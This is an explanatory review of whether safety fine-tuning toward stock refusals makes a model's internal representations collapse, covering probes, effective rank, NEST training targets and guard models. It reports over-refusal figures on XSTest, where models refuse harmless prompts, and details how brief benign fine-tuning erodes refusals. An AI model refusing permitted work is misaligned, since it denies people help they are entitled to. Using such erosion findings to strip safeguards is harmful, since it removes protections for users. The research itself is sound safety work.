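# Whether safety training makes a model's internal representations more alike, and which capabilities are lost

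## What safety training does and what collapse would mean

Safety training is any training that developers give an AI model after its main training to stop it from producing or retrieving harmful content. Much of it is repetitive. The training data may pair a request for help burgling a house with the same reply as a request for help forging a prescription, though the two have little in common. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) describes the typical refusal as a fixed apology followed by a statement of inability. Developers can similarly train models that match pictures with captions by redirecting many unsafe items toward one safe vector. In both cases, many harmful inputs share one target. Many-to-many targets instead differ with the content of each harmful input. One reply might explain the law on prescriptions, and another might suggest calling a locksmith.

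The worry is that if a model learns one response to many different inputs, it may also stop telling those inputs apart internally and lose capabilities that depend on the differences. Representational collapse is a loss of differences between the internal representations of different inputs, so that they can no longer be used to tell the inputs apart. Mode collapse concerns only outputs, and means that a model's answers concentrate on a few typical ones. Either can happen without the other. A model could refuse many requests in the same words, for example, and still represent them differently.

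### From prompt to representation to word

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token gather information from the others. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) gives the example of "bank", which takes its meaning from a nearby "river". A second operation then processes each token's vector separately. Both operations add their results to a running vector called the residual stream, which the next layer reads. The vector at each layer, also called a hidden state, is the model's representation of the input at that point.

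At the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This produces a score for each vocabulary token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A model turns a prompt into thousands of numbers at every layer and, at the end, into one word. Very different vectors can and do lead to the same word. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped the hidden states of 14 pretrained models by the token that came next in the text and measured how much of the total variation lay within the groups. The share was between 79% and 91% in 13 of the models and 69% in GPT-2 XL, which Abrahao flags as a degenerate case.

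Training on ordinary text rewards a model for keeping track of context, because the right word depends on it. Abrahao proves for a simple binary case that hidden states must stay spread out in proportion to how much the choice of word depends on context. This is reassuring for ordinary text, but it doesn't guarantee that hidden states stay spread out for prompts that all get the same refusal, because the wording of that refusal doesn't depend on the prompt.

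### What the training methods push on

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights so that the model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. Three further methods then shape how it responds to requests.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on example prompts paired with the desired responses. *Select and Improve* (2026) writes the objective as the sum of log π(y | x) over all pairs of a prompt x and a response y, where π(y | x) is the probability the model assigns to y given x. Training raises this sum. With a stock refusal, y is the same for every x, which makes SFT the clearest example of a many-to-one target.

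Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, a preferred one y_w and a rejected one y_l. Its loss, which training lowers, is

−log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), with r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, π_ref is a frozen reference model, and β sets how strongly departures from that model count. Even if the preferred response is the same refusal every time, the rejected responses differ with the prompt, such as instructions for burglary or for forgery, so the training signal is not entirely uniform.

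Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores for its own responses instead of on target text. A reward function scores each response, and training raises the expected score. The scores may come from a second model trained to predict human rankings, or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right. Many wordings of a refusal can receive the same reward, so the objective does not require the model to converge on one, though it may still do so.

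### A toy case

Training toward a fixed word changes hidden states very differently from training toward a fixed vector, even though both targets are many-to-one. A small calculation shows why. It treats a single hidden state h as an adjustable weight that gradient descent moves directly.

Suppose first that the target is a fixed word y, say the opening word of a refusal. The scores are Wh, the softmax turns them into probabilities p, and the usual cross-entropy loss is −log p_y. The derivative of this loss with respect to the scores is p − e_y, where e_y has a 1 in the place of the target word and 0 everywhere else. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to h is Wᵀ(p − e_y). One step of size η therefore gives h' = h − ηWᵀ(p − e_y). For two prompts a and b, subtracting one update from the other leaves

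h'_a − h'_b = (h_a − h_b) − ηWᵀ(p_a − p_b).

If the model makes similar predictions for the two prompts, the last term is close to zero, so both states shift by nearly the same amount and the distance between them barely changes. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, the refusal word's score is the first coordinate of h, and the other word's score is always 0. The burglary prompt's state is (0, 2) and the forgery prompt's is (0, −2), so they are 4 apart. Both give the refusal word a probability of one half, so a step with η = 0.1 moves both by 0.05 along the first coordinate. They stay 4 apart however many steps follow, because the loss doesn't depend on the second coordinate.

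Now let the target be a fixed embedding c, with the loss ‖h − c‖². The gradient is 2(h − c), and one step gives

h' = (1 − 2η)h + 2ηc.

Subtracting again cancels c and leaves the whole gap multiplied by 1 − 2η. At η = 0.1, each step multiplies the gap by 0.8, so ten steps reduce a distance of 4 to about 0.43. The gap shrinks in every direction, including directions unrelated to harm.

The toy example leaves out a lot. Real training changes weights, and the same weights produce the hidden states of every prompt, so an update meant for the burglary prompt also moves the hidden states of the forgery prompt and even those of a request for a cake recipe. Real models also have many layers, and a difference that vanishes at one layer may persist at an earlier one. Many training recipes also include a loss that keeps the representations of harmless inputs close to what they were, which works against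 general shrinkage.

### When a shared label does squeeze states together

A more serious complication is that training a network to give many inputs the same ordinary output label can also shrink the differences between their internal representations. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained image classifiers with cross-entropy and continued long after the networks had stopped making errors on the training images. Across seven datasets and three families of network, the variation among the last-layer states of images with the same label became negligible. They named this neural collapse.

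The two-word example can behave the same way. Its first coordinate keeps growing as the refusal becomes more certain, so a constant gap of 4 shrinks relative to the size of the vectors. Adding a small penalty on the size of h, as theoretical models of neural collapse do, makes the second coordinate decay toward zero, because nothing in the loss keeps it from shrinking. A fixed word then also pulls states together, but slowly and as a side effect, whereas a fixed embedding does so at once.

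A network's internal states can visibly collapse without losing the information that distinguishes them, at least in image classifiers of the size that Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared one label. A network trained on the five merged labels arranged its last-layer states in five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts. Inside each cluster, an automatic grouping method found two smaller ones that matched the original classes. A linear classifier trained on labels reconstructed from these smaller clusters reached 93% accuracy on the original ten-class test, about what the same architecture achieves when it trains on all ten labels. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes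 through the data.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on artificial languages. One language had 800 inputs describing coloured shapes and eight labels such as "red circle". Early in training, the internal states for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue stars, although the labels did not indicate that red circles and red squares had anything in common. With enough capacity and training time, this structure faded, and the states in the last layer moved toward depending only on the label. Earlier layers could keep the original structure. The length of a safety fine-tune and the layer measured may therefore matter as much as the choice of target.

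### Effective rank

Studies of collapse often report a single number, the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of representations really uses. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, define it for any matrix. Stack the hidden states of many prompts as rows, compute the singular values (the amounts by which the matrix stretches along each of its principal directions), and divide them by their sum so that they form a distribution p_1, p_2 and so on. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of that distribution:

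exp( −Σ p_k log p_k ).

Four equal values give a result of 4, while the values 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is 4 in both cases. The result always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank.

Effective ranks are comparable only when they are computed the same way. Multiplying a matrix by a constant leaves its effective rank unchanged, so in the fixed-embedding toy example, a researcher who first subtracts the average state will find the same effective rank before and after training, even though every distance has fallen by almost nine tenths. A researcher who skips the subtraction will see the effective rank drop toward 1, because the shared target c dominates the states. Some studies use the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are proportional to the squares of the singular values of the centred data. Squaring exaggerates imbalance, so the skewed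 example above would score about 1.003 instead of 1.18.

Directions that account for little of the variation in a model's representations can still matter to its performance. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia-1B, a small open model that answered 84% of a set of science questions correctly. When they kept only the ten directions along which its representations varied most, accuracy fell to 23%. When they removed those ten and kept all the rest, accuracy was 85%.

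The same group tracked the effective rank of an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3.1, through its post-training. Effective rank rose during SFT and DPO, and fell during RL with mechanically checked rewards, so fine-tuning on example responses need not narrow a model's representations. By contrast, *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026), which compared individual internal features before and after training, found that SFT discarded a considerable portion of the original model's features while adding many new ones, and that RL left most of the originals in place. The two findings are compatible because effective rank measures how many directions a model uses, not whether they are the original ones. Neither study isolates the effect of a fixed refusal.

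### Telling erased, unused and unexpressed abilities apart

The term "representational collapse" was used in fine-tuning research before stock refusals were an issue. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, defined it as "the degradation of generalizable representations of pre-trained models during the fine-tuning stage". They argued that the distance a representation moves is a poor measure of damage, since adding a constant to every vector changes the distance without doing any harm. Instead, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model of the time, to judge the sentiment of sentences, froze it, and trained a simple linear layer on top for each of six other language tasks. The linear layers performed worse after standard fine-tuning than after methods that limited how far the model could change. They also trained the model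 on a series of tasks, testing after each one how well a linear layer could still recover sentiment, and found that the scores fell with standard fine-tuning.

None of this involved safety. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, later applied a similar term to whole sequences of post-training, including safety tuning. They use it to mean an excessive concentration of hidden states and say that it does not mean a loss of all ability. Concentration is only a hint that safety training has made a model worse at something, and three more direct tests are available.

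One way to test for collapse is to check whether a linear probe can still detect the distinction. A probe is a simple classifier, ŷ = g(Wh + b), that a researcher trains on a model's frozen hidden states h to predict some property of the input, such as whether it concerns burglary or forgery. The probe does not affect the model. The method goes back at least to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). High accuracy shows that the information is present, but as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, low accuracy may mean either that the information is absent or that the probe is too simple to find it.

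A successful probe also does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, treats as a main limitation of the method. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example in which a network takes three numbers i, j and k and outputs their sum. One of its hidden units holds i + j, another holds k and a third holds i + j + k. Probes read the first two perfectly, but the output depends only on the third, so removing the first two would not change it.

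Researchers therefore need to test whether the model's behaviour still depends on the distinction. They can give the model tasks that require the distinction, or remove the information from its hidden states and see whether its answers change. In a safety-trained model, refusals can hide an ability that remains. A model that declines to discuss burglary may still be able to sort police reports into burglaries and forgeries, so the test should use tasks that don't trigger a refusal.

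The last test is retraining. If a few examples restore an ability much faster than a comparable model could learn it from scratch, most of the machinery behind it was probably still there. Without that comparison, new learning can be mistaken for recovery. The retraining method also matters. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning first pushed a behaviour's probability close to zero, and RL then failed to revive it in one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, under any of the reward schemes. RL strengthens behaviours that a model already produces occasionally, so it can't reward one that never appears. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence of erasure, and supervised examples are a fairer test.

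Together the tests separate three conditions that look identical to a user who sees only the refusal.

| Condition | Can a probe read the distinction? | Does behaviour use it? | What should brief retraining do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | No, at any layer | No | Work little faster than learning from nothing |
| Unused | Yes | No, even on tasks that draw no refusal | Reconnect it fairly quickly |
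| Merely unexpressed | Yes | Yes, where no refusal gets in the way | Bring it back very quickly |

Real cases will be messier. A distinction can weaken without vanishing, or survive in the middle layers and fade near the output.

### XSTest

Several of the cases use *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a behavioural test of over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests. It includes 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones, 25 in each of ten types. Some use words with two meanings, as in a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Others use figures of speech, involve harmless targets or fictional settings such as video games, or ask about definitions or historical events. Two types ask about discrimination but make either the group or the complaint absurd, and two ask for private details of public entities or fictional characters.

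A model that answered everything would score perfectly on the safe prompts, so the suite adds 200 unsafe ones, made by changing their wording as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Human annotators sort each reply into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which covers replies that decline and then answer anyway. Automatic scoring is cheaper but less accurate. A search for stock phrases classified 13.2% of GPT-4's replies to the safe prompts as refusals, while annotators counted 8.4%, including partial refusals. The search wrongly flagged one reply about disposing of a dead hamster because the reply began by saying sorry for the loss.

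XSTest's prompts are single English sentences, and Röttger and colleagues caution that failing on them reveals a specific weakness, while passing proves little in general. The test also doesn't measure collapse directly, because it checks only whether a model's behaviour distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones. A model could pass while representing burglary and forgery as the same thing, or fail badly while its hidden states kept every kind of harm distinct.

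## Training on a fixed refusal sentence

Refusals resemble one another far more than other answers do. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues gave 1,000 normal and 1,000 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and counted how often each five-word opening appeared. The most common opening began about 1% of answers to normal instructions and over 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information". Shorter openings repeat even more often. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, began 96% of its answers to harmful prompts with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

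These models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Refusals were still mostly explicit and often condemned the request, though models also softened them by offering safer alternatives. The study classifies refusals by their manner, so it doesn't show how often newer models repeat the same words.

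### Learning one sentence for every harm

Zhang and colleagues suspected that a stock refusal is easy to learn and easy to lose because it has so little to do with the request. They fine-tuned a model on a mix of harmful and harmless instructions, pairing the harmful ones with one of three targets: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence that was fluent but unrelated, or an answer specific to each prompt. They scored how closely the model's output matched the target. The model learned to match either fixed sentence almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, both on the training prompts and on harmful prompts it had never seen. Prompt-specific answers scored much lower throughout.

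A good explanation can use different words from the reference text, so the model may have learned safe answers despite that lower score. The comparison between the two fixed sentences is more informative. The model learned to refuse much as it learned to recite an irrelevant sentence, and both behaviors carried over to new harmful prompts. Both tasks require it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but, as in the toy case with a fixed word, the loss doesn't directly push it to keep its representations of burglary and forgery apart or to merge them.

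The group also measured how strongly each target would change the model at the start of training. They computed the gradient for the output head, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into word scores, using Llama-3-8B and the same four harmful prompts each time. The last column compares each gradient's direction with that of the fixed refusal's gradient, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

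| Target | Loss | Gradient norm | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.56 | 1.00 |
| Arbitrary fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.37 | 0.30 |
| Refusal with one fixed explanation | 4.30 | 26.22 | 0.23 |
| Prompt-specific answer | 1.23 | 7.34 | −0.05 |

Most of this pattern probably reflects how unlikely the target words were under the model. In the notation of the toy case, the gradient of one token's loss with respect to W is (p − e_y)hᵀ, and its norm is ‖p − e_y‖ times ‖h‖. The first factor is at most about 0.14 if the model gives the target word a probability of 90%, and at least 0.99 if the model gives it 1%. The losses also support this explanation. If they are averages per token, as is usual, the model gave a typical word of the fixed refusal a probability of about 0.1%, and a typical word of the prompt-specific answer about 29%.

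Repetition may add to the effect, because four copies of one sentence update the same rows of the matrix, while the updates from four different answers partly cancel out. Length may also matter, because words late in a long answer are easier to predict from the words before them, which lowers the average loss.

So a fixed refusal is initially about as unlikely under the model as an arbitrary sentence, and training on it requires a similarly large change. But the directions of the two changes overlap only modestly, with a cosine of 0.30. The refusal with one fixed explanation falls in between, which suggests that adding an explanation isn't enough if every prompt gets the same one. These results don't measure collapse, because the gradients cover one batch of four prompts and only the final matrix, with the rest of the network frozen, so they don't show what happens to the hidden states.

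### Explaining the particular harm

Zhang and colleagues propose an alternative, NEST (Naturalness-Enhanced Safety Targets). It uses many-to-many targets, pairing each harmful prompt with its own answer, which explains what is harmful about that request and steers toward something safer. In the set for Llama-3-8B, the answers average 117 words, and only 0.2% open with a conventional refusal phrase.

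The main experiment trained three base models on 9,000 harmless instructions and 1,000 harmful ones. The harmful instructions came with one of three kinds of answer: refusals drawn at random from a fixed set, the ordinary answers of the model's instruction-tuned sibling, or NEST answers. Each model then trained on another 10,000 instructions, all harmless, as a developer might do to adapt it to a new task. The table shows the percentage of answers to AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful prompts, that a judge model rated harmful.

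| Model | Target | After safety training | After further benign training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3 | 74.8 |
| | Sibling's ordinary answers | 46.5 | 63.8 |
| | NEST | 28.8 | 58.7 |
| Mistral-7B | Stock refusals | 23.9 | 86.5 |
| | Sibling's ordinary answers | 18.3 | 73.2 |
| | NEST | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Stock refusals | 41.9 | 79.8 |
| | Sibling's ordinary answers | 37.7 | 68.7 |
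| | NEST | 35.1 | 60.6 |

NEST models ended 16 to 19 percentage points less harmful than models with stock refusals, but part of that gap was there from the start. On Qwen, the share of harmful answers rose more with NEST (30 points) than with stock refusals (26 points). The share of initially safe behaviour that survives may be a fairer measure of durability, and by that measure NEST lasted longer on all three models. With stock refusals, the rate of safe answers fell to 50% of its starting level on Qwen, 18% on Mistral and 35% on Llama, compared with 58%, 33% and 61% with NEST. All three NEST models still answered more than half of the harmful prompts harmfully.

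The siblings' ordinary answers produced well over half of NEST's final improvement, even though two of the three siblings are the models whose refusals start so similarly. Much of the benefit therefore came from dropping the stock sentences and didn't require a special explanation for every harm.

Further training on mathematics gave a similar result. After Llama-3-8B was trained on 7,473 school-level maths problems, its refusal rate on AdvBench fell from 61% to 16% with stock refusals and from 68% to 34% with NEST. The differences were smaller under DPO, with a final gap of only 2 to 4 points between preference pairs chosen on NEST's principles and the dataset's own pairs of safer and less safe answers. Neither set of pairs relied on one fixed refusal, so this comparison is a weak test of many-to-one targets.

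An answer that explains a danger can also reveal harmful details about it. A grader checked Llama's answers for usable harmful detail and found at least a moderate amount in 20.8% of answers with NEST and 23.5% with stock refusals. At a stricter threshold, NEST's rate was higher, at 5.2% compared with 4.0% for stock refusals.

### What else the models lost

Zhang and colleagues found little difference between targets in how much the models' answers to ordinary instructions overlapped with reference answers, either before or after the benign training. This is only limited evidence that fixed refusals did no broader damage, because word overlap is a crude measure of ability and harmful examples made up only a tenth of the safety training. Raising the share of NEST examples to as much as 80% did reduce performance on ordinary instructions, so a large share of safety data can harm performance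 even when the answers vary.

Broader tests gave similar results. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned models on stock refusals, on explanations without a refusal sentence, or on both, and tested them on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 53.9, 53.3 and 54.1 respectively, and Mistral-7B averaged 46.2, 47.7 and 47.1. Scores on individual benchmarks differed more, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with training on refusals alone, training on explanations alone lowered Llama's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU by 4 points and raised Mistral's by 7. These comparisons would miss any damage that all three kinds of safety training did equally.

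The lack of a difference is slightly surprising. *RL's Razor* (2025) links the loss of earlier abilities in fine-tuning to how far the new task moves a model's output probabilities from the original model's. A fixed refusal starts out very improbable, so training on it might be expected to do more damage than training on a natural explanation. The change may have been mostly limited to harmful prompts, because the training data also included thousands of ordinary answers to harmless ones.

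Over-refusal was also about the same in the NEST experiment. On XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 9.2% of the safe prompts after training on stock refusals, 8.0% after training on its sibling's ordinary answers and 9.6% with NEST. The gap between stock refusals and NEST is one prompt out of 250. The models refused 76.0%, 78.0% and 75.5% of the unsafe prompts, in the same order. In this experiment, training on stock refusals mainly made the model's safety less durable. It didn't noticeably reduce general ability or make the model worse at recognising harmless requests.

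Kim and Kim found that stock refusals made over-refusal worse. Each training set had 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, and only the replies to the harmful requests differed. Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 71% of XSTest's safe prompts when those replies were explanations alone, 48% when they were stock refusals alone, and 39% when they were a stock refusal followed by an explanation. It complied with 2% to 3% of AdvBench's harmful prompts in all three cases.

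Repeating the same opening was a problem even when it wasn't a refusal. When Kim and Kim placed "Thank you for asking!" before each explanation, the 71% for explanations alone fell to 44%. Using 15 different wordings of the refusal raised the 39% for the fixed sentence to 55%, still well below 71%. The model seems to learn a repeated opening as a habit that superficial cues can trigger. In another version of the training data, only the replies to requests containing the word "shoot" began with a refusal. The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word, 72% instead of 88%, while its answers to harmless questions about killing, stealing or drugs hardly changed.

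The two groups may disagree because their training data and scoring differed. Zhang and colleagues used nine harmless examples for every harmful one, while Kim and Kim used four. More harmless examples may teach a model where to stop refusing, whatever sentence it refuses with. Kim and Kim also scored more strictly, counting evasive and overly cautious answers as failures. A fixed refusal can therefore cause over-refusal, but doesn't always.

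### Length, grounding and likelihood

NEST answers differ from stock refusals in at least three ways: they are longer, they refer to the particular request, and the original model assigns them a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate the effects of these differences. They did check whether the judge gave answers better scores just for being longer, and found no sign of it. Among answers that refused, NEST's averaged 71 words and stock refusals 17, but their average harmfulness scores were the same.

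Kim and Kim's experiments separate two of the three for over-refusal, but not for durability. Cutting the explanations to one sentence, about the length of a stock refusal, preserved most of their advantage in all four model families. Naming the action also helped. Llama-3.1-8B answered 80% of XSTest's safe prompts with explanations such as "counterfeiting money is illegal", but 66% when the same explanations referred only to "this kind of behavior". Referring to the particular request therefore matters in its own right, at least for telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

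Zhang and colleagues put more weight on likelihood, which they measured by perplexity. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means the original model assigns the text a higher probability per token. Within each of the three pairings of model and dataset, higher perplexity correlated with a larger later rise in harmfulness, at between 0.49 and 0.67. Pooling all the settings reduced the correlation to 0.28, so perplexity accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Below a perplexity of about 3, further decreases brought no proportional gain.

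Measuring the rise in harmfulness also favours models that start out unsafe, because they have little safety left to lose. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so they train models to return to a refusal after a harmful beginning. One variant used stock refusals in this form. On Llama-3-8B, these had a perplexity of 3.6, the same as NEST. The harmful share rose only from 77% to 82%, compared with 35% to 61% for NEST. The variant left the model far less safe at both points, even though its smaller rise makes it look more durable.

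A comparison using DPO gives better evidence that the likelihood of the training answers matters. For each harmful prompt, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 answers from one model, Alpaca-7B, and chose the preferred answers from only the safe ones. After further benign training, the model gave harmful answers to 58.6% of test prompts if the preferred answers had been the least surprising, 61.0% if they had been random, and 65.8% if they had been the most surprising. Because all the preferred answers came from the same pool of safe answers, differences in safety at the outset explain less of the result here. The least surprising answers may still have been longer or more specific than the others.

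### Forgotten or disconnected

Zhang and colleagues examined the models' internal representations in only one experiment. They trained linear probes to separate 300 harmful prompts from 300 ordinary instructions, using the hidden state of each prompt's last token, before the model began its answer. Accuracy was about 99.7% in early, middle and final layers for the base model, the model trained on fixed refusals and the NEST model. Training on fixed refusals had therefore not erased the difference between these two groups. However, the groups came from different datasets, so the probes may have relied on phrasing or topic. The experiment also didn't test whether the models could still tell one kind of harm from another, which is the distinction that training many prompts toward one refusal would most plausibly collapse.

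A competing explanation for fragile safety places the fault near the model's output. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 10,000 explicit refusals until it gave no unsafe answers on a test of harmful requests. Training on just 100 harmless examples then raised the share of unsafe answers to 59.6%. The researchers converted the hidden states at each layer into word scores to see which words the model favored before it answered. Scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but scores for compliance words rose earlier and higher. Apparently, the model still registered a reason to refuse but no longer acted on it, which makes the distinction unused rather than erased in the terms of the earlier table.

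Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Guo and colleagues copied hidden states from the safe model into the damaged one, and doing this at the last layer restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had over compliance words. But copying at the last layer is almost bound to work, because only the final conversion into words comes after it. Copying at earlier layers had a smaller effect, which is more informative because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers overrode the signal.

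Starting the model's answer with a refusal phrase also cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that its safety-related representations had survived. Yet when Qi and colleagues began a Llama-2 base model's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, even though that model had never had safety training. Models learn in pretraining to continue a refusal sensibly, so success with a prefix is weak evidence of what safety training left behind.

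Ten safety examples brought the unsafe share back to zero. This recovery fits a broken connection better than an erased ability, but a full test would also measure how many examples a model without the earlier safety training needs. The harmless examples also lowered the same model's MMLU score from 63% to 47%. Guo and colleagues' results suggest how refusals can fail while the model still recognises harm, but they include no comparison between fixed refusals and varied answers.

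### When a guard model fails

Guard models, which screen the inputs or outputs of other AI systems, take many-to-one training further by producing a label instead of a refusal. The Granite Guardian models, for example, answer "Yes" if a text is risky and "No" if it isn't (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024, *Granite Guardian*). Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless instructions and compared their final-layer hidden states before and after.

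The drift ratio is based on 32 directions identified in each model, which are meant to capture the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It measures how far the hidden states moved along those directions relative to their total movement. CKA measures how similar the overall arrangement of the states remained, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical).

| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Drift ratio | CKA |
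|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.0-2B | 85% | 0% | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 5% | 15% | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.65 | 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues conclude that Granite Guardian failed most completely because it concentrated its representation of harm in a few directions, which made it efficient but brittle. If that is right, a very narrow safety representation could be dangerous even when it works well at first. But they infer the concentration largely from the drift ratio, which they could compute only after the damage. A direct test would measure concentration beforehand and use it to predict which model would fail.

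The measure of behaviour is also doubtful. It uses only 20 prompts and a keyword search for refusals, but these models are designed to classify text. LlamaGuard "refused" only 5% of harmful prompts before any fine-tuning, and this low figure reflects the test more than the model.

Granite Guardian's internal measurements need particular caution because they may reflect a numerical fault. After fine-tuning, its CKA, the distance between its average harmful and harmless states, and the similarity of its states to the originals were all reported as 0.00. Gradual training rarely makes hidden states coincide exactly, but a fault that turned them all into zeros would produce these values. It would also produce a high drift ratio if the original states lay mostly along the 32 chosen directions. When training included a penalty on movement along those directions, the same model kept a CKA of 0.98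 and refused 75% of the prompts. That result doesn't show whether the model trained without the penalty collapsed or had a numerical fault.

WildGuard is a more believable example of partial failure. Its refusals fell from 35% to 5%, and the success rate of attacks, as scored by a separate judge, rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The distance between the average harmful and harmless states fell from 11.0 to 7.9, but the spread within each group also shrank, so the two groups were about as easy to separate as before. Hossain and colleagues attribute the failure to the step that turns the representation into a decision, much as Guo and colleagues do for refusals.

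## Measuring hidden states before and after safety training

The guard models failed because of harmless fine-tuning after their safety training. To learn whether safety training itself makes hidden states more alike, researchers need to measure them before and after that training. Few have done this directly, and the closest studies measured quite different things.

### A model that learns to output nothing

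In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied safety fine-tuning in transformers with about three million parameters, which they trained on an artificial language. Each input combined a string of 15 to 25 symbols with two operations, each of which replaced every symbol with another according to a fixed rule. Some combinations of operations and string counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb".

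The models first learned to carry out every instruction. In safety training, they kept doing so for safe inputs but learned to map all unsafe inputs to a string of identical "null" symbols, an almost purely many-to-one target.

Jain and colleagues then compared the weights before and after safety training. They focused on the MLP, the part of each layer that processes each token's vector separately. Suppose W is the MLP's first weight matrix and a is the vector that reaches it. Before safety training the matrix outputs Wa. Afterwards it outputs

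(W + ΔW)a = Wa + ΔWa,

where ΔW is the change in the weights. For safe inputs, ΔWa was close to zero, so the layer treated them much as before. For unsafe inputs it was larger, and it pointed mostly in directions that W itself never writes to. Mathematicians call these directions the null space of Wᵀ. An unsafe input therefore gains a component that the old matrix could not have produced, which later layers can use as a cue to output null.

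For example, suppose a layer takes two numbers, one for topic and one for harm, and outputs three. Its original weights, W, copy topic and harm into the first two outputs and leave the third at zero. Safety training adds a ΔW that writes five times the harm value into the third output. The output for burglary, (1, 1), is now (1, 1, 5), and the output for forgery, (−1, 1), is (−1, 1, 5), while the output for a cake recipe, (1, 0), stays at (1, 0, 0). Both crimes have moved away from the recipe, but the distance between them is still 2.

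In the real models, W turned 192 numbers into 768, so at least 576 output directions were unused, and even a random change would mostly have landed there. Ordinary instruction training is a more informative baseline than a random change, and it wrote to the unused directions less than safety training did.

Safe and unsafe inputs also formed separate clusters. For each input, Jain and colleagues took the distance from its state to the average unsafe state and subtracted the distance to the average safe state. The result should be positive for safe inputs and negative for unsafe ones. The clusters were clearest in the deeper layers, and they were further apart after DPO or unlearning than after SFT. Unlearning here means training that makes the null answer more likely and the unsafe answer less likely.

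### Do unsafe inputs stay different from one another?

Sending unsafe inputs toward a null space may sound like deleting them, but the algebra suggests otherwise. If ΔW writes only to directions that W doesn't use, then for two unsafe inputs a and b,

‖(W + ΔW)(a − b)‖² = ‖W(a − b)‖² + ‖ΔW(a − b)‖².

The last term can't be negative, so this step can't bring the two inputs closer together. The equation is exact only if the directions are perfectly separate, and it covers one matrix, before the layer applies its nonlinear function. Safety training also changes earlier layers, which could bring a and b closer together before they reach this matrix.

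One measurement points toward narrowing. After DPO, a single direction accounted for 62% of the variance among unsafe inputs in the last layer, compared with 12% among safe inputs. Jain and colleagues describe the unsafe states as becoming low-rank. But a direction's share can grow without any other difference shrinking. If four directions each have a variance of 1 and one variance grows to 4.9, that direction holds 62% of the total. The effective rank falls from 4 to about 2.9, yet no two inputs have moved closer together. Jain and colleagues also report that the largest value changed most during training, which fits this explanation at least partly.

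They measured these states around the point where the model starts its answer. Every unsafe input has the same correct next symbol there, so the states are most likely to converge at that point. States at earlier positions, where the model processes the request, could remain distinct.

The models' accuracy scores suggest that much of the information does survive. The table shows percentages for the higher of two learning rates.

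| Training method | Unsafe input, null output | Unsafe input, instructed output | Disguised unsafe input, instructed output |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.8 | 51.6 | 100 |
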